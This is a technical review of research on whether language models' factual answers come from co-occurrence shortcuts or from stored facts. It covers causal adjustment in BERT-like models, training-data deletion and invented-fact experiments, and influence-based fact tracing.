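For exact match, one pair of cases concerns the network that aired *True Detective*. The training text contains "HBO released True Detective" but not "HBO is to debut True Detective". The model answered "Netflix" to both prompts, so neither case counts as a match. For pattern-object co-occurrence, one pattern for capitals appeared most often with the objects Serbia and Uganda. The model completed "Ankara, the capital of ___" with "Turkey", which matches neither object and suggests that the model used the subject, Ankara. For subject-object co-occurrence, Apple's browser, Safari, appears with "Apple" in 269 sentences and with "Google" in 256. The model completed "Safari is a product of ___" with "Apple", so the treated case is a match and the control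 case is not.

The facts come from LAMA and the wordings from ParaRel. The researchers counted sentences in English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, the two sources used to train BERT and the first version of ALBERT. RoBERTa's original training text is not public, so they trained a new RoBERTa-base on the same two sources.

### From a causal graph to a formula

The researchers first drew a causal graph by hand, revising it until they agreed on it. In the graph, facts about the world influence how often a subject and an object share a sentence. These counts, the facts and the available patterns produce the sentences of the training text, which shape the model. The model and the prompt produce the answer. A missing arrow is also an assumption, since it means one variable has no direct effect on another.

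For subject-object co-occurrence, the main problem is this backdoor path:

most frequent partner? ← number of shared sentences → training text → model → answer

The number of training sentences that mention both Safari and Apple helps determine whether Apple is the company that appears most often with Safari. It also determines how much text about the two together the model is trained on. The model could therefore predict Apple because it was trained on many such sentences, whether or not another company appeared with Safari more often.

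To remove this kind of bias, researchers look for a set of variables Z that satisfies the backdoor criterion. As *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) explains, Z must contain no consequence of the treatment X, and it must block every path between X and the outcome Y that starts with an arrow into X. If it does, the effect of setting X follows from observed data:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σz P(Y | X, Z=z) P(Z=z)

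The formula calculates the outcome rate separately for each value of Z, then averages these rates, weighting each by how common that value is overall. A plain comparison would instead weight them by how common each value is among the treated or control cases.

Here is an invented example. Suppose 70% of all cases have a low number of shared sentences and 30% have a high number.

| Shared sentences | Share of all cases | Match rate if the object is the subject's most frequent partner | Match rate if it is not |
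|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The adjusted match rates are:

P(match | do(most frequent)) = 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.52

P(match | do(not most frequent)) = 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.355

The adjusted effect is 0.52 − 0.355 = 0.165, or 16.5 percentage points.

But the most frequent partners usually have high counts. Suppose the high group holds 70% of the treated cases but only 10% of the control cases. The raw match rates are then 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.68 for treated cases and 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.285 for control cases. The raw gap is 0.395, more than twice the adjusted effect, and about 0.23 of it comes from the difference in counts.

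Elazar and colleagues adjust for subject-object co-occurrence using five groups of counts: 0–1, 2–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and more than 1,000 sentences containing both. To estimate the effect of exact match, they adjust for the pattern, whether the fact is true and the subject-object count. For pattern-object co-occurrence, they adjust only for whether the exact sentence appears in the training text.

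Adjusting only for the training sentence looks insufficient. In the graph the researchers describe, the pattern affects both its most frequent object and the prompt's text, and this adjustment does not block the path through the prompt. Comparing cases with the same pattern blocks that path, so the estimate depends on how the researchers chose their pairs as well as on the formula.

### Choosing which cases to compare

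The researchers use what they call type preservation to exclude absurd cases such as "Barack Obama was born in math". They pair each subject only with objects that appear in LAMA for the same relation, so birthplaces are compared only with other birthplaces. They also restrict the model's answers to that list of objects. Otherwise it might complete "True Detective was originally aired on ___" with "TV", which is true but doesn't name a network.

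They then use matching to pick the control cases. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, says matching aims to imitate a randomised experiment by finding treated and control groups with similar characteristics. In the co-occurrence tests, both cases in a pair have the same subject and pattern, so the subject's fame and the wording's difficulty cannot differ between them.

Matching also changes which cases the estimate describes. According to *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment*, it mainly estimates the effect on treated cases, because researchers often leave out control cases that resemble no treated case. In the invented example, the effect is 15 points in the low group and 20 points in the high group. Weighting by the treated cases gives an average of 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 20 = 18.5 points rather than 16.5. The study's estimates similarly describe each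 subject's top two partners and provide little information about the rest of the list.

The last component is a set of 194 "anti-patterns" for 35 relations. An anti-pattern is a phrase that takes the same type of answer as the relation but should usually have a different answer. For example, "X was sold to Y" is an anti-pattern for "X is a product of Y". One researcher wrote the anti-patterns and another checked them. They could not reuse phrases from other LAMA relations because some relations often share an answer, as when people work in the country where they were born, and with phrases that take another type of answer, the model would give answers outside the list.

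Anti-patterns are the best part of the design because they keep the subject and change the relation. If the pattern had no effect, the model would answer "Apple" for Safari under both relations. In the published example, the model named Boeing as the buyer of Safari, which is wrong but shows that the pattern affected the answer. In the Paris example, the pattern made no difference, and the model answered "France" even to "Paris is not the capital of ___".

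Some anti-patterns are less clear. Several are negations, such as "X is not located in Y" and "X never listens to Y music", and the results of Yoon and colleagues suggest that a model may ignore "not" even when it has stored the fact well. Others can have the same answer as the original, so a model could give the subject's most frequent partner without ignoring the words. For example, HBO is a sensible completion of "Writers from ___ wrote the series True Detective".

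### Results across 32 models

The table shows the average treatment effects in percentage points. The MultiBERTs are 25 copies of BERT-base trained with different random starting parameters and data orders, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across them.

| Model | Subject-object | Pattern-object | Exact match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-base | 18.54 | 12.42 | 2.95 |
| BERT-large | 19.81 | 9.27 | 4.14 |
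| MultiBERTs (average) | 17.83 ± 0.58 | 9.12 ± 1.16 | 3.73 ± 1.18 |
| ALBERT-base | 14.51 | 3.10 | 5.38 |
| ALBERT-large | 13.95 | 8.15 | 6.32 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 15.18 | 6.69 | 4.24 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 16.52 | 6.47 | 4.89 |
| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.83 | 16.62 | 5.39 |

(The paper's running text swaps the MultiBERT averages for exact match and pattern-object co-occurrence. The results for the other BERT models suggest that its table is correct.)

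The results varied little among the MultiBERTs, so the ordering in BERT is not an accident of one training run. The effects did not consistently grow or shrink with model size.

In the retrained RoBERTa, the order of the two co-occurrence effects is reversed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that this may be because RoBERTa, unlike BERT and ALBERT, isn't trained to predict whether two pieces of text belong together, but one retrained model can't establish that. This RoBERTa also seems to have learned few facts. Its accuracy on LAMA was around 22% for most of its training, although it did well on a standard reading test. A model that has learned little about a subject may have to rely more on the pattern, which would produce the same reversal.

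The researchers saved this RoBERTa after each of its 83 passes through the training text. Both co-occurrence effects levelled off after about 20 passes. The exact-match effect stayed near zero for 30 passes and then slowly rose to 5.39, but LAMA accuracy did not rise similarly. This is consistent with the model gradually memorising particular sentences without this helping it answer new prompts.

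### Large differences between relations

Results differ widely between relations, which the overall averages don't show. The next table gives the three smallest and three largest average effects in the MultiBERTs.

| Hypothesis | Smallest effects | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Continent (−0.57), developer (−0.22), original language of a show (0.00) | Member of (20.46), genre (30.89), religion (42.00) |
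| Pattern-object | Part of (0.00), country of citizenship (0.02), field of work (0.28) | Original language of a show (27.01), genre (50.31), member of (50.34) |
| Subject-object | Occupation (0.01), place of birth (1.93), field of work (1.96) | Continent (50.78), capital of (57.64), manufacturer (57.73) |

The paper uses Barack Obama's birthplace as its example when it introduces subject-object co-occurrence, but the effect for place of birth is only 1.93 points. On this measure, when BERT-like models are asked where a person was born, they hardly favour the place that appears most often with that person over the second most frequent one.

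The three largest subject-object effects all have another plausible explanation. Manufacturers often appear in the names of their products, as in "Apple Watch". A capital city's most frequent partner is usually its country, which is also the correct answer. In the continent relation, Antarctica is the correct answer in 72% of cases, according to Wiland and colleagues. If it is also the most frequent partner of exactly those subjects, a model that always answered "Antarctica" would match the top partner for 72% of subjects and the runner-up for at most 28%. The subject-object effect would then be at least 44 points before any adjustment for counts, even though the model ignores the subject.

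The exact-match results have a similar weakness. The two cases in a pair differ in their wording, and natural wordings are more likely to appear in Wikipedia and also to work well as prompts. In a relation with only a few wordings, one good wording could produce much of the effect even if the model hasn't memorised any sentence. The analysis adjusts for the wording pattern, but that only works if the same pattern supplies both treated and control cases.

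### One answer counted twice

In the exact-match test, the two cases in a pair are different prompts, so the model can answer them differently. In the two co-occurrence tests, both cases use the same subject and pattern, which means they are the same prompt and have the same answer. The "control" is a second candidate to compare with that answer. Before the adjustment for counts, the subject-object effect is therefore:

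share of prompts answered with the top partner − share answered with the runner-up

No model in this comparison was trained on data in which more sentences pair Safari with Google than with Apple. The estimate assumes that if the top partner lost its rank, its match rate would be the same as the runner-up's.

This also conflicts with a usual condition for such estimates. In *Propensity score matching after multiple imputation when a confounder has missing data*, the condition is that one patient's treatment must not influence another patient's outcome. Here, Google can become Safari's top partner only if Apple loses that position. And since the model gives a single answer, that answer can't match both Apple and Google.

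The resulting number is hard to interpret because a model that never uses the shortcut can produce the same value as one that does. Suppose one model follows the shortcut on 18 of 100 prompts and otherwise chooses the top partner and the runner-up equally often. The difference is 18 points. Suppose another model recalls every fact, and the correct answer is the top partner for 50 prompts, the runner-up for 32 and some other object for 18. The difference is again 18 points.

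Adjusting for counts should remove some of this overlap, but the groups are broad. Paris shares about ten times as many sentences with France as with Germany, but both counts fall in the top group, so the adjustment treats them as equal.

### What the controls rule out

Elazar and colleagues ran three controls. One was an artificial model that always uses the shortcut and scores 100 by design. Another used untrained models with random parameters, which score between −0.12 and 0.48 for subject-object co-occurrence. The subject-object effects in trained models must therefore come from training, though they could come from learned facts as well as learned shortcuts. For pattern-object co-occurrence, the random models range from −3.52 to 3.58, so ALBERT-base's effect of 3.10 is no larger than an untrained model can produce.

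The third control is an oracle that always gives the correct answer from the database. Its effect is 0.23 points for subject-object co-occurrence, zero for pattern-object co-occurrence and 1.62 points for exact match. At face value, the subject-object result resolves the objection in the invented example, because perfect recall produces almost no effect.

The oracle's low scores are hard to explain under the procedure as published. On "Safari is a product of ___", it would answer "Apple", which matches the top partner and not the runner-up. Such cases should be common, since choosing the top partner gave the correct answer about 60% of the time in Kang and Choi's test. Anti-patterns would weaken the effect but not remove it, because there are only 194 of them, compared with ParaRel's 328 ordinary patterns. The researchers attribute the low scores to their "experimental design" but don't show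 the calculation.

The sample cases in the paper don't resolve this either. "Apple" is counted as a match for Safari on the ordinary prompt, but "France" is marked as a non-match for "Paris, the capital of ___", although France is both the top partner and the model's answer. If the actual calculation excludes correct answers, the effects are strong evidence of a shortcut, but if it follows the Safari case, some of the 18.54 points probably reflect ordinary knowledge. Separate results for ordinary patterns and anti-patterns would help settle this, but the published tables combine them.

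### Confounders outside the graph

The method depends on having measured every variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable, and describe unobserved confounding as the "Achilles heel" of studies like theirs.

Matching pairs on subject and pattern controls well for differences between subjects but poorly for differences between objects. France, for example, is likely to be the top partner of many subjects because it appears often in Wikipedia, and a model may also prefer "France" as an answer whatever the subject. Matching cannot remove this preference because the two cases in a pair always have different objects. Adjusting for the number of sentences an object shares with one subject removes at most part of it.

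Overlap between names may also confound the estimate. The causal graph has no direct connection between subjects and objects, but the subject "Fiat Multipla" contains the object "Fiat". This overlap makes Fiat more likely to appear in the same sentences as the car, and it also gives the model an easy clue to the answer.

A sensitivity analysis, which the researchers leave to future work, would estimate how strong a hidden confounder has to be to explain the result. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that having the answer in the subject's name raises the match rate by 60 points, and that this feature is 30 points more common among top partners than among runners-up. The feature would then produce a difference of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18 points, about as much as the whole effect in BERT-base. It is probably too rare outside relations such as manufacturer to have this much influence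 overall, but for manufacturer it could explain a large part of the 57.73 points.

The restricted answer lists create a different problem. A model that would have said "TV" or "the city" must name one of the listed objects, and a weak association may be enough to decide which. The answers the study measures could therefore depend more on co-occurrence than the model's free answers do.

### Does 18.54 points mean 18.54% of predictions?

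Elazar and colleagues take the BERT-base result to mean that 18.54% of the model's predictions will be "based on" the object that appears most often with the subject. An average effect would not generally support this reading, even if it were estimated perfectly.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define a quantity closer to what the phrase suggests. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of cases in which the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. An experiment reveals how often the outcome occurs under each condition, but not whether the same cases are responsible. It therefore gives only a range:

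max[0, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), P(Y=0 | do(X=0))]

With the adjusted rates from the earlier example, 0.52 and 0.355, the average effect is 16.5 points, but the share of cases where the cause makes the difference could be anywhere from 16.5% to 52%. It is exactly 16.5% only if the cause never prevents the outcome (monotonicity). This assumption is fairly plausible here, since becoming the subject's top partner should rarely make an object less likely as an answer. The published tables give the difference between the two rates but not the rates themselves, so the upper limit for BERT-base is unknown.

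"Based on" could also refer only to the answers that matched the top partner. In Tian and Pearl's terms, the probability of necessity is the share of these answers that would not have occurred without the cause. In the same example, it would be 0.165 / 0.52, or about 32%, if the treatment were random and monotonicity held. The same rates therefore give either 16.5% or 32%, depending on which predictions the percentage describes.

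On this argument, 18.54% would be a minimum if the causal estimate were sound. But correct answers and popular objects may account for part of that figure, in which case the true effect is smaller. The safest reading is that, after adjustment for broad groups of counts, BERT-base chose the top partner about 18.5 percentage points more often than the runner-up, on a mixture of ordinary and altered prompts.

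### Other attempts to estimate causes from training data

No later study appears to have applied this adjustment to autoregressive or much larger models. Recent work instead makes a stronger case for controlling the training text directly. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) compared correlations with true effects in artificial languages, where they could calculate exactly what a model should learn.

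One study generated text with probabilistic automata, which move at random between states and produce a symbol at each step. For the correlational estimate, it varied the probabilities or the automata, drew a text from each version, trained a model on each text, and related how often an item occurred to how well the model had learned it. For the causal estimate, it forced the item to occur a chosen number of times without changing which automata were in the sample. The two estimates differed in all three settings. In one, which used many automata with dozens of states, the correlational trend ran in the opposite direction to the causal one. Automata that rarely produced an item also tended to have structures that affected how easy the item was to learn.

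This is more a warning about raw counts than a test of the backdoor formula. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues knew which automaton had produced each text, so they could in principle have adjusted for it, but nobody has a comparable description of everything that makes two names appear together often in Wikipedia.

A different method avoids retraining by using the order in which a model sees its data. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, wanted to know how much training on a passage improves a model's ability to predict that passage. They compared saved copies of the model from before and after it saw a batch of text, and subtracted the change on text it never trained on:

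effect = (trained text after − trained text before) − (untrained text after − untrained text before)

For example, if the score on the trained text rises by 0.6 and the score on the untrained text rises by 0.2, the estimated effect is the difference, 0.4. The method assumes that both scores would have changed by the same amount without the training, and that a batch has no effect before the model sees it. These assumptions are more credible than a complete causal graph because developers usually shuffle the training text, so chance largely decides when a model sees each passage. Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models and found that larger models memorise passages more strongly and for longer.

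The method suits questions such as the effect of exact match, where the treatment is seeing a particular text. It is harder to apply to subject-object co-occurrence, because whether Safari appears more often with Apple or Google isn't random.

Two newer studies of factual knowledge edit the training text instead of relying on adjustment. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* cites the 2022 study when it acknowledges that answers may come from "shallow cues". It removes facts from the training text and uses harder wrong answers to limit such cues. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the first author of the 2022 study, classes that study among "observational analyses" and retrains models on edited text. Removing the documents that mention both subject and object lowered accuracy on newly learned facts, but accuracy stayed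 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always gives the relation's most common object.

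## Changing the training text and training again

Researchers who retrain a model on edited text don't have to list every confounder, because they decide exactly which sentences differ between the two models' training data. To save compute, most of these studies use small models or edit only a short stretch of training. They find that a model loses many correct answers when its training text doesn't mention the subject. More surprisingly, a model trained on plain statements of a fact can learn little more than a loose association, and the passages that most raise the probability of an answer often don't state the fact.

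### Removing facts from Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues start with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and code. They continue training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in some of the original data so that the model keeps what it learned in English. They repeat this with several versions of the Persian text, which differ in how much information they contain about the same 500 facts. The main aim is to test whether a model can use facts learned in English when prompted in Persian, but the results also show how much its answers depend on particular sentences.

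The facts cover 20 relations, with 25 facts for each. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested candidates, and a native Persian speaker checked them and discarded or replaced the unsuitable ones. The subject is famous worldwide in 386 facts and comes from the Persian-speaking world in the other 114. The researchers avoided pairs with nearly identical names, such as Germany and German. They also left out some very common subjects, because deleting every sentence about Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft would have removed about 6% of the text.

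The researchers test each fact by completing a Persian sentence with the correct answer and with each of four wrong ones, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They take the model's answer to be the candidate with the highest log-probability per token, averaged over five wordings. "Hard" wrong answers are close to the correct one, while "random" ones come from other facts with the same relation.

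| Training text | Persian tokens removed | Persian accuracy, hard wrong answers | Persian accuracy, random wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English only | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| The same, without sentences that name subject and object together | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| The same, without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
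| The same, with neutral sentences in place of those that name the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| The same, without randomly chosen sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

The last row is a control for the amount of text deleted. Deletion can harm a model simply by leaving it less to learn from, and some deletions are large. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, removed about 30% of their training text. For the control, Oji and colleagues deleted random sentences but kept every sentence that names a subject or object from the 500 facts. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or three facts. Deleting a similar amount of text about the subjects lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, so that fall must come from what the deleted sentences contained.

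Deleting only the sentences that name both subject and object lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, less than half the drop from the wider deletion. One likely reason is that text often spreads a fact over several sentences. In "Einstein was a physicist. He was born in Ulm", neither sentence contains both names, so both would survive this deletion. The results for facts that the model got wrong in English support this explanation, since it could hardly have transferred those facts from English. It still got 30.1% of them right in Persian after the narrower deletion, but only 24.4% after the wider one, almost the same as the English-only model (24.1%).

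The effect also varied by relation. When all sentences about the subject were missing, accuracy fell from 96% to 48% for naming the country a city is the capital of, and from 92% to 52% for continents. It did not fall for places of death, because the model had not learned those facts even from the full Persian text.

Replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones tests whether familiarity with a name helps by itself. In the main test, familiarity seemed to reduce accuracy, which fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. But with prompts phrased as questions and answers, the version with neutral sentences did better, averaging 31.1% against 28.2%. The effect of seeing the name in other sentences therefore remains unclear.

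Oji and colleagues define the quantity they want to estimate as a controlled effect, in which they hold the other sources of an answer fixed:

E[Y | do(X = 1, P = 0, C = 0)] − E[Y | do(X = 0, P = 0, C = 0)]

The effect to be estimated is how much more often a model answers correctly in Persian when its English training text contains the fact than when it doesn't, given that the Persian text lacks the fact and shallow cues are unavailable. The researchers approximate accuracy with the fact in English by deleting every sentence about the subject from the Persian text and using hard wrong answers, which gives 32.4%. They can't measure accuracy without it because they have no English model trained without these facts. They expect it to be close to chance, or 20%, which would make the effect 12.4 points. Using the English-only model's 26.0% instead gives 6.4 points. A better comparison would be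 a model that has learned Persian but has seen the facts in neither language. It would probably guess better than the English-only model, which can barely process Persian, so even 6.4 points may be too high.

### Hard and random wrong answers

The researchers used different rules to choose hard wrong answers for each relation. For a capital city, they included the country's largest other cities and the capitals of its neighbours. For an Iranian's birthplace, they included other major Iranian cities. They also included cities where the person grew up or became famous, which makes the test harder for a model that picks a place often mentioned with the person.

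Random wrong answers raised accuracy in every version, by 5.4 to 15.0 points. The comparison between general and Persian-related facts is the clearest sign that random wrong answers reward cues about names and regions. The next table covers only facts that the model had answered correctly in English.

| Model | Wrong answers | General facts | Persian-related facts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No Persian sentences about the subject | Hard | 41.5% | 25.0% |
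| No Persian sentences about the subject | Random | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| English only | Hard | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| English only | Random | 31.8% | 44.2% |

With random alternatives, the models did much better on the Persian-related facts than on the general ones. A Persian name suggests an Iranian city, and a random list of cities may contain only one. When all five cities were Iranian, the name didn't help and the advantage largely disappeared. The figures for Persian-related facts with hard alternatives are imprecise, though. The first model got only 21.1% of these facts right in English, so its 25.0% is about six correct answers out of 24.

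The benefit from random alternatives was larger for models trained on more text about the subject. It was 15.0 points with the full Persian text, 10.0 points without sentences about the subject and 5.4 points for the English-only model. So the cues probably come from more than the spelling of the name. Articles about a person also reveal a region, a period and a profession, which all help eliminate random alternatives.

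Heuristics may not explain the whole gap, because a model that has stored a fact weakly may also rank the right answer above a distant alternative but not above a close one. A correct answer on the hard test does not prove that the model recalled the fact either, because the correct answer is often also the one that appears most with the subject.

### What deletion cannot separate

Like the deletion by Kandpal and colleagues, these deletions remove both sentences that state the fact and sentences that only mention the same names. Deleting the sentences that contain both "Einstein" and "Ulm" removes "Einstein was born in Ulm" but also "Ulm named a street after Einstein", so the 6.6-point fall could come from losing either kind of sentence. Deleting every sentence about Einstein removes even more of both kinds.

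Nadkarni and colleagues made similar changes to short stretches of early training in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They looked for facts that a model began to answer correctly at a particular checkpoint. They replaced documents in the training text just before that checkpoint and trained the model on that stretch again, five times for each condition.

In a more drastic version, they replaced every document that named either the subject or the object, 17.3–43.7% of the documents. This prevented the model from learning the facts, while accuracy on other facts barely changed. They also moved documents that named both from the next stretch of training into the current one, and the model learned more of the corresponding facts early, though not all of them. The model kept some accuracy when they replaced only the documents naming both, but earlier training text still contained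 such documents, so this is not evidence that models learn facts without co-occurrence.

A more informative experiment would remove only statements of the fact from one copy of the text, and only the other passages where subject and object appear together from a second copy. Someone would have to judge whether each document states the fact, but language models can now help. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to label a sample of their documents. Most of the documents that named both subject and object were on a related topic, but only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question. The researchers did not use these labels to choose what to remove.

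Deletion can also change answers about other facts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a model similar to GPT-2 on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested it on 3,221 facts from *BEAR* whose subject and object appear together at least ten times in that text. For every fact the model had learned, they deleted the sentences that named both the subject and the object. They also deleted sentences that named only one of them, unless that name appeared at least 30,000 times. The first model had scored 20.5%, and a second model trained on the remaining text scored only 3.2 points lower.

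This small net change combines larger losses and gains. The first model's score of 20.5% corresponds to about 660 facts, and the second model failed on 261 facts that the first had learned. If both figures use the same standard, the second model missed about 40% of what the first had learned, but learned roughly 160 other facts. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some of the gains came from deleting text that supported competing answers. With less text about Warsaw, for example, a model is less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some changes may also be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once and gave the two models their text in different orders.

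The model still recalled the other 60% of the learned facts, even though the filter had removed most of the direct evidence for them. The filter probably missed some mentions, and it left many sentences about common names such as France. A model can also be right by giving a popular answer, without any evidence about the subject. Christoph and colleagues (2025) found correct answers even for facts whose subject and answer they never found together in the training text. They attribute these to preferences for certain answers and to transfer from related facts.

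*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) comes close to deleting every name in the training text, replacing names with placeholders for their type. The software misses 10–13% of mentions, mostly of rarer names, and the researchers leave pronouns in place. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this study as evidence that anonymising names suppresses the learning of facts. But a placeholder hides the statement and the association equally, so this method can't separate their effects either.

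### Plain and indirect statements of invented facts

Researchers have more control with invented facts, because they can write every sentence in which the subject and object appear. Zhang and colleagues compared text that states facts about invented countries plainly (the "Narrative" text) with text that states them indirectly (the "Referencing" text). The Referencing text might say that Copperton is green and that the capital of Andoria is green.

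The comparison ratio is the probability a model gives the correct city divided by the probability it gives a random one. The negation ratio is the correct city's probability without "not" divided by its probability with "not". Suppose a model gives Copperton a probability of 0.9 after "The capital city of Andoria is" and gives a random city 0.001. The comparison ratio is 900. If Copperton still has a probability of 0.8 after "is not", the negation ratio is only about 1.1. Training on plain statements produced this pattern of a high comparison ratio and a low negation ratio, but training on the indirect text did not.

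Zhang and colleagues interpret a high comparison ratio with a negation ratio near 1 as a sign that the model has learned only co-occurrence. Yoon and colleagues' results make this interpretation less certain, since models often ignore "not" when they are confident of an answer. The Narrative text also trains the model to produce "Copperton" directly after "The capital city of Andoria is", which could make it more likely to produce "Copperton" in the negated sentence too. The next table provides other evidence by showing accuracy on questions that require more than repeating a sentence.

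| Question | Llama 3 8B, plain text | Llama 3 8B, indirect text | Gemma 7B, plain text | Gemma 7B, indirect text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct: the animal Copperton is famous for | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Reverse: the city famous for its lion | 52.5% | 97.5% | 49.9% | 92.5% |
| Comparison: which of two cities' famous animals runs faster | 65.0% | 84.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| Two-step: the animal that Andoria's capital is famous for | 38.8% | 92.5% | 36.2% | 81.2% |

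The indirect text also led to better results on reverse questions, and its advantage persisted in a larger model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 35.0% on two-step questions after training on the plain text and 91.2% after training on the indirect text. The comparison questions offer two options, so Gemma's 55.0% is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The results are harder to interpret because two of the three published indirect templates are multiple-choice questions, which list four cities and give the letter of the correct one. Only the third uses colours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training on the multiple-choice templates makes a high score on their multiple-choice test meaningless. Practice at answering questions might also help with the other tests.

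The indirect text doesn't fully remove co-occurrence, either. Within each passage, four cities appear equally often with Andoria. But the correct city, Copperton, appears in every passage about Andoria, and the researchers choose the other three at random. If those three come from the same list of 20, each incorrect city appears in only about 16% of the passages (3/19). A model that tracked which cities share passages with Andoria could still identify Copperton. So the experiment compares plain statements with indirect ones, rather than text with and without co-occurrence.

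The Narrative text contained only statements of the facts, yet the models learned something from it that behaved like a loose association. So even an experiment that deleted only statements of a fact could not show that the model had been using those statements for fact recall.

### Resetting layers after training

To find which layers had changed in a useful way, Zhang and colleagues reset the parameters of some layers to their values before the new training. They reset the first layer, then the first two, and so on, testing the model each time. They then did the same starting from the last layer.

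After training on plain statements, the model relied mainly on changes in the middle layers to answer direct questions. After training on indirect text, it relied on changes in the lowest third of the layers. For multiple-choice questions, it relied on changes in the lowest third in both cases. The researchers conclude that the middle layers store co-occurrence and the lowest third stores facts. This goes a little beyond the test, which shows only that the model needs the changes in certain layers to answer. Resetting only some layers also produces a combination of parameters that never existed during training, so part of the damage may come from layers that no longer work well together.

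The researchers then used this result to improve training on plain statements. They trained the model as usual, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers and trained it on the same text again. They reasoned that a model quickly learns associations that let it predict the training text about as well as possible, after which its errors no longer cause it to learn anything more. Resetting the upper layers largely removes these associations, so the errors return, but it keeps what the lower layers have learned.

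Resetting the upper layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and training it again raised its accuracy on two-step questions from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lowest ten layers gave 40.5%, so restricting where the model could learn was not enough to produce the same gain. On questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia articles, resetting added only 2.1 points (30.9% to 33.0%). These gains fit the explanation, but resetting a different set of layers might also help, by giving the model a second chance to learn the same text. Comparing the two resets would test whether the gain depends on resetting the upper layers in particular.

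### From 20 invented facts to pretraining

Zhang and colleagues say that they did not study pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text.

The researchers' own explanation suggests that the problem should be smaller in pretraining. They attribute it to the model learning to predict a few sentences almost perfectly, after which further training teaches it little. They tried between 3 and 20 passes over the same short text, which makes near-perfect prediction easy. In pretraining, a common fact appears in many different sentences, some of them indirect, and a model usually sees each passage only a few times. The researchers suggest that this variety may be why models learn usable facts in pretraining at all. The problem may persist for rare facts, which may appear in only a handful of similar sentences.

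In a test with real facts recently added to Wikipedia, indirect text again worked better than plain statements, but the difference was smaller than with invented facts. Before any further training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 27.4% of the questions that combine facts. It answered 61.3% after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on indirect text, a gap of 13.3 points compared with 53.7 for the invented facts. This test also involved further training of a finished model.

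Training a new model on invented facts would be more informative. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) does this with invented biographies, which lets the researchers attribute correct predictions of certain words to acquired knowledge and measure that knowledge throughout training. Adding plain statements about some of the people and indirect ones about others would show whether the difference also arises when a model learns facts and language together.

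### Tracing an answer back to training passages

Fact tracing starts from a model's answer and looks for the training passages that produced it, whereas experiments with deletion or invented facts start by changing the training text and then measure the answer. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced the task and a way to score methods for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*.

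In principle, the influence of a passage z on a question q is the difference that leaving out z would make:

effect of z on q = loss on q after training without z − loss on q after training with z

The loss is a number that falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. A positive effect therefore means that the passage helped. Measuring this directly would require a new model for every passage, so influence functions estimate it from a single trained model:

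influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(q) and g(z) are gradients, lists of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on the question and on the passage. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the passage should also improve the answer. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves, and researchers have to approximate it for large models. The simplest methods ignore H, multiply the two gradients entry by entry, and add up the results.

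Suppose a model has two parameters and the question has the gradient (1, 2). A short passage that states the fact has the same gradient, so it scores 1×1 + 2×2 = 5. A long, irrelevant passage has the gradient (10, 0). It scores 10 and ranks first only because its gradient is large. Dividing each gradient by its norm changes the scores to 1 and 0.45, so the relevant passage ranks first.

Akyürek and colleagues trained the mT5 model further on sentences from T-REx and selected facts that it answered correctly only after this training. They then tested whether tracing methods could find the sentences that state those facts. For comparison, they used BM25, a standard search method that doesn't use the model. It ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to rare words.

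The researchers scored each method by the reciprocal rank of the first sentence that states the fact, averaged over questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, BM25 scored 77.6, a method based on the model's internal representations 64.3 and the best gradient method 62.4. But the gradient method scored 100 and BM25 87.7 on invented facts about numbered entities, which the researchers worded in several ways to reduce word overlap.

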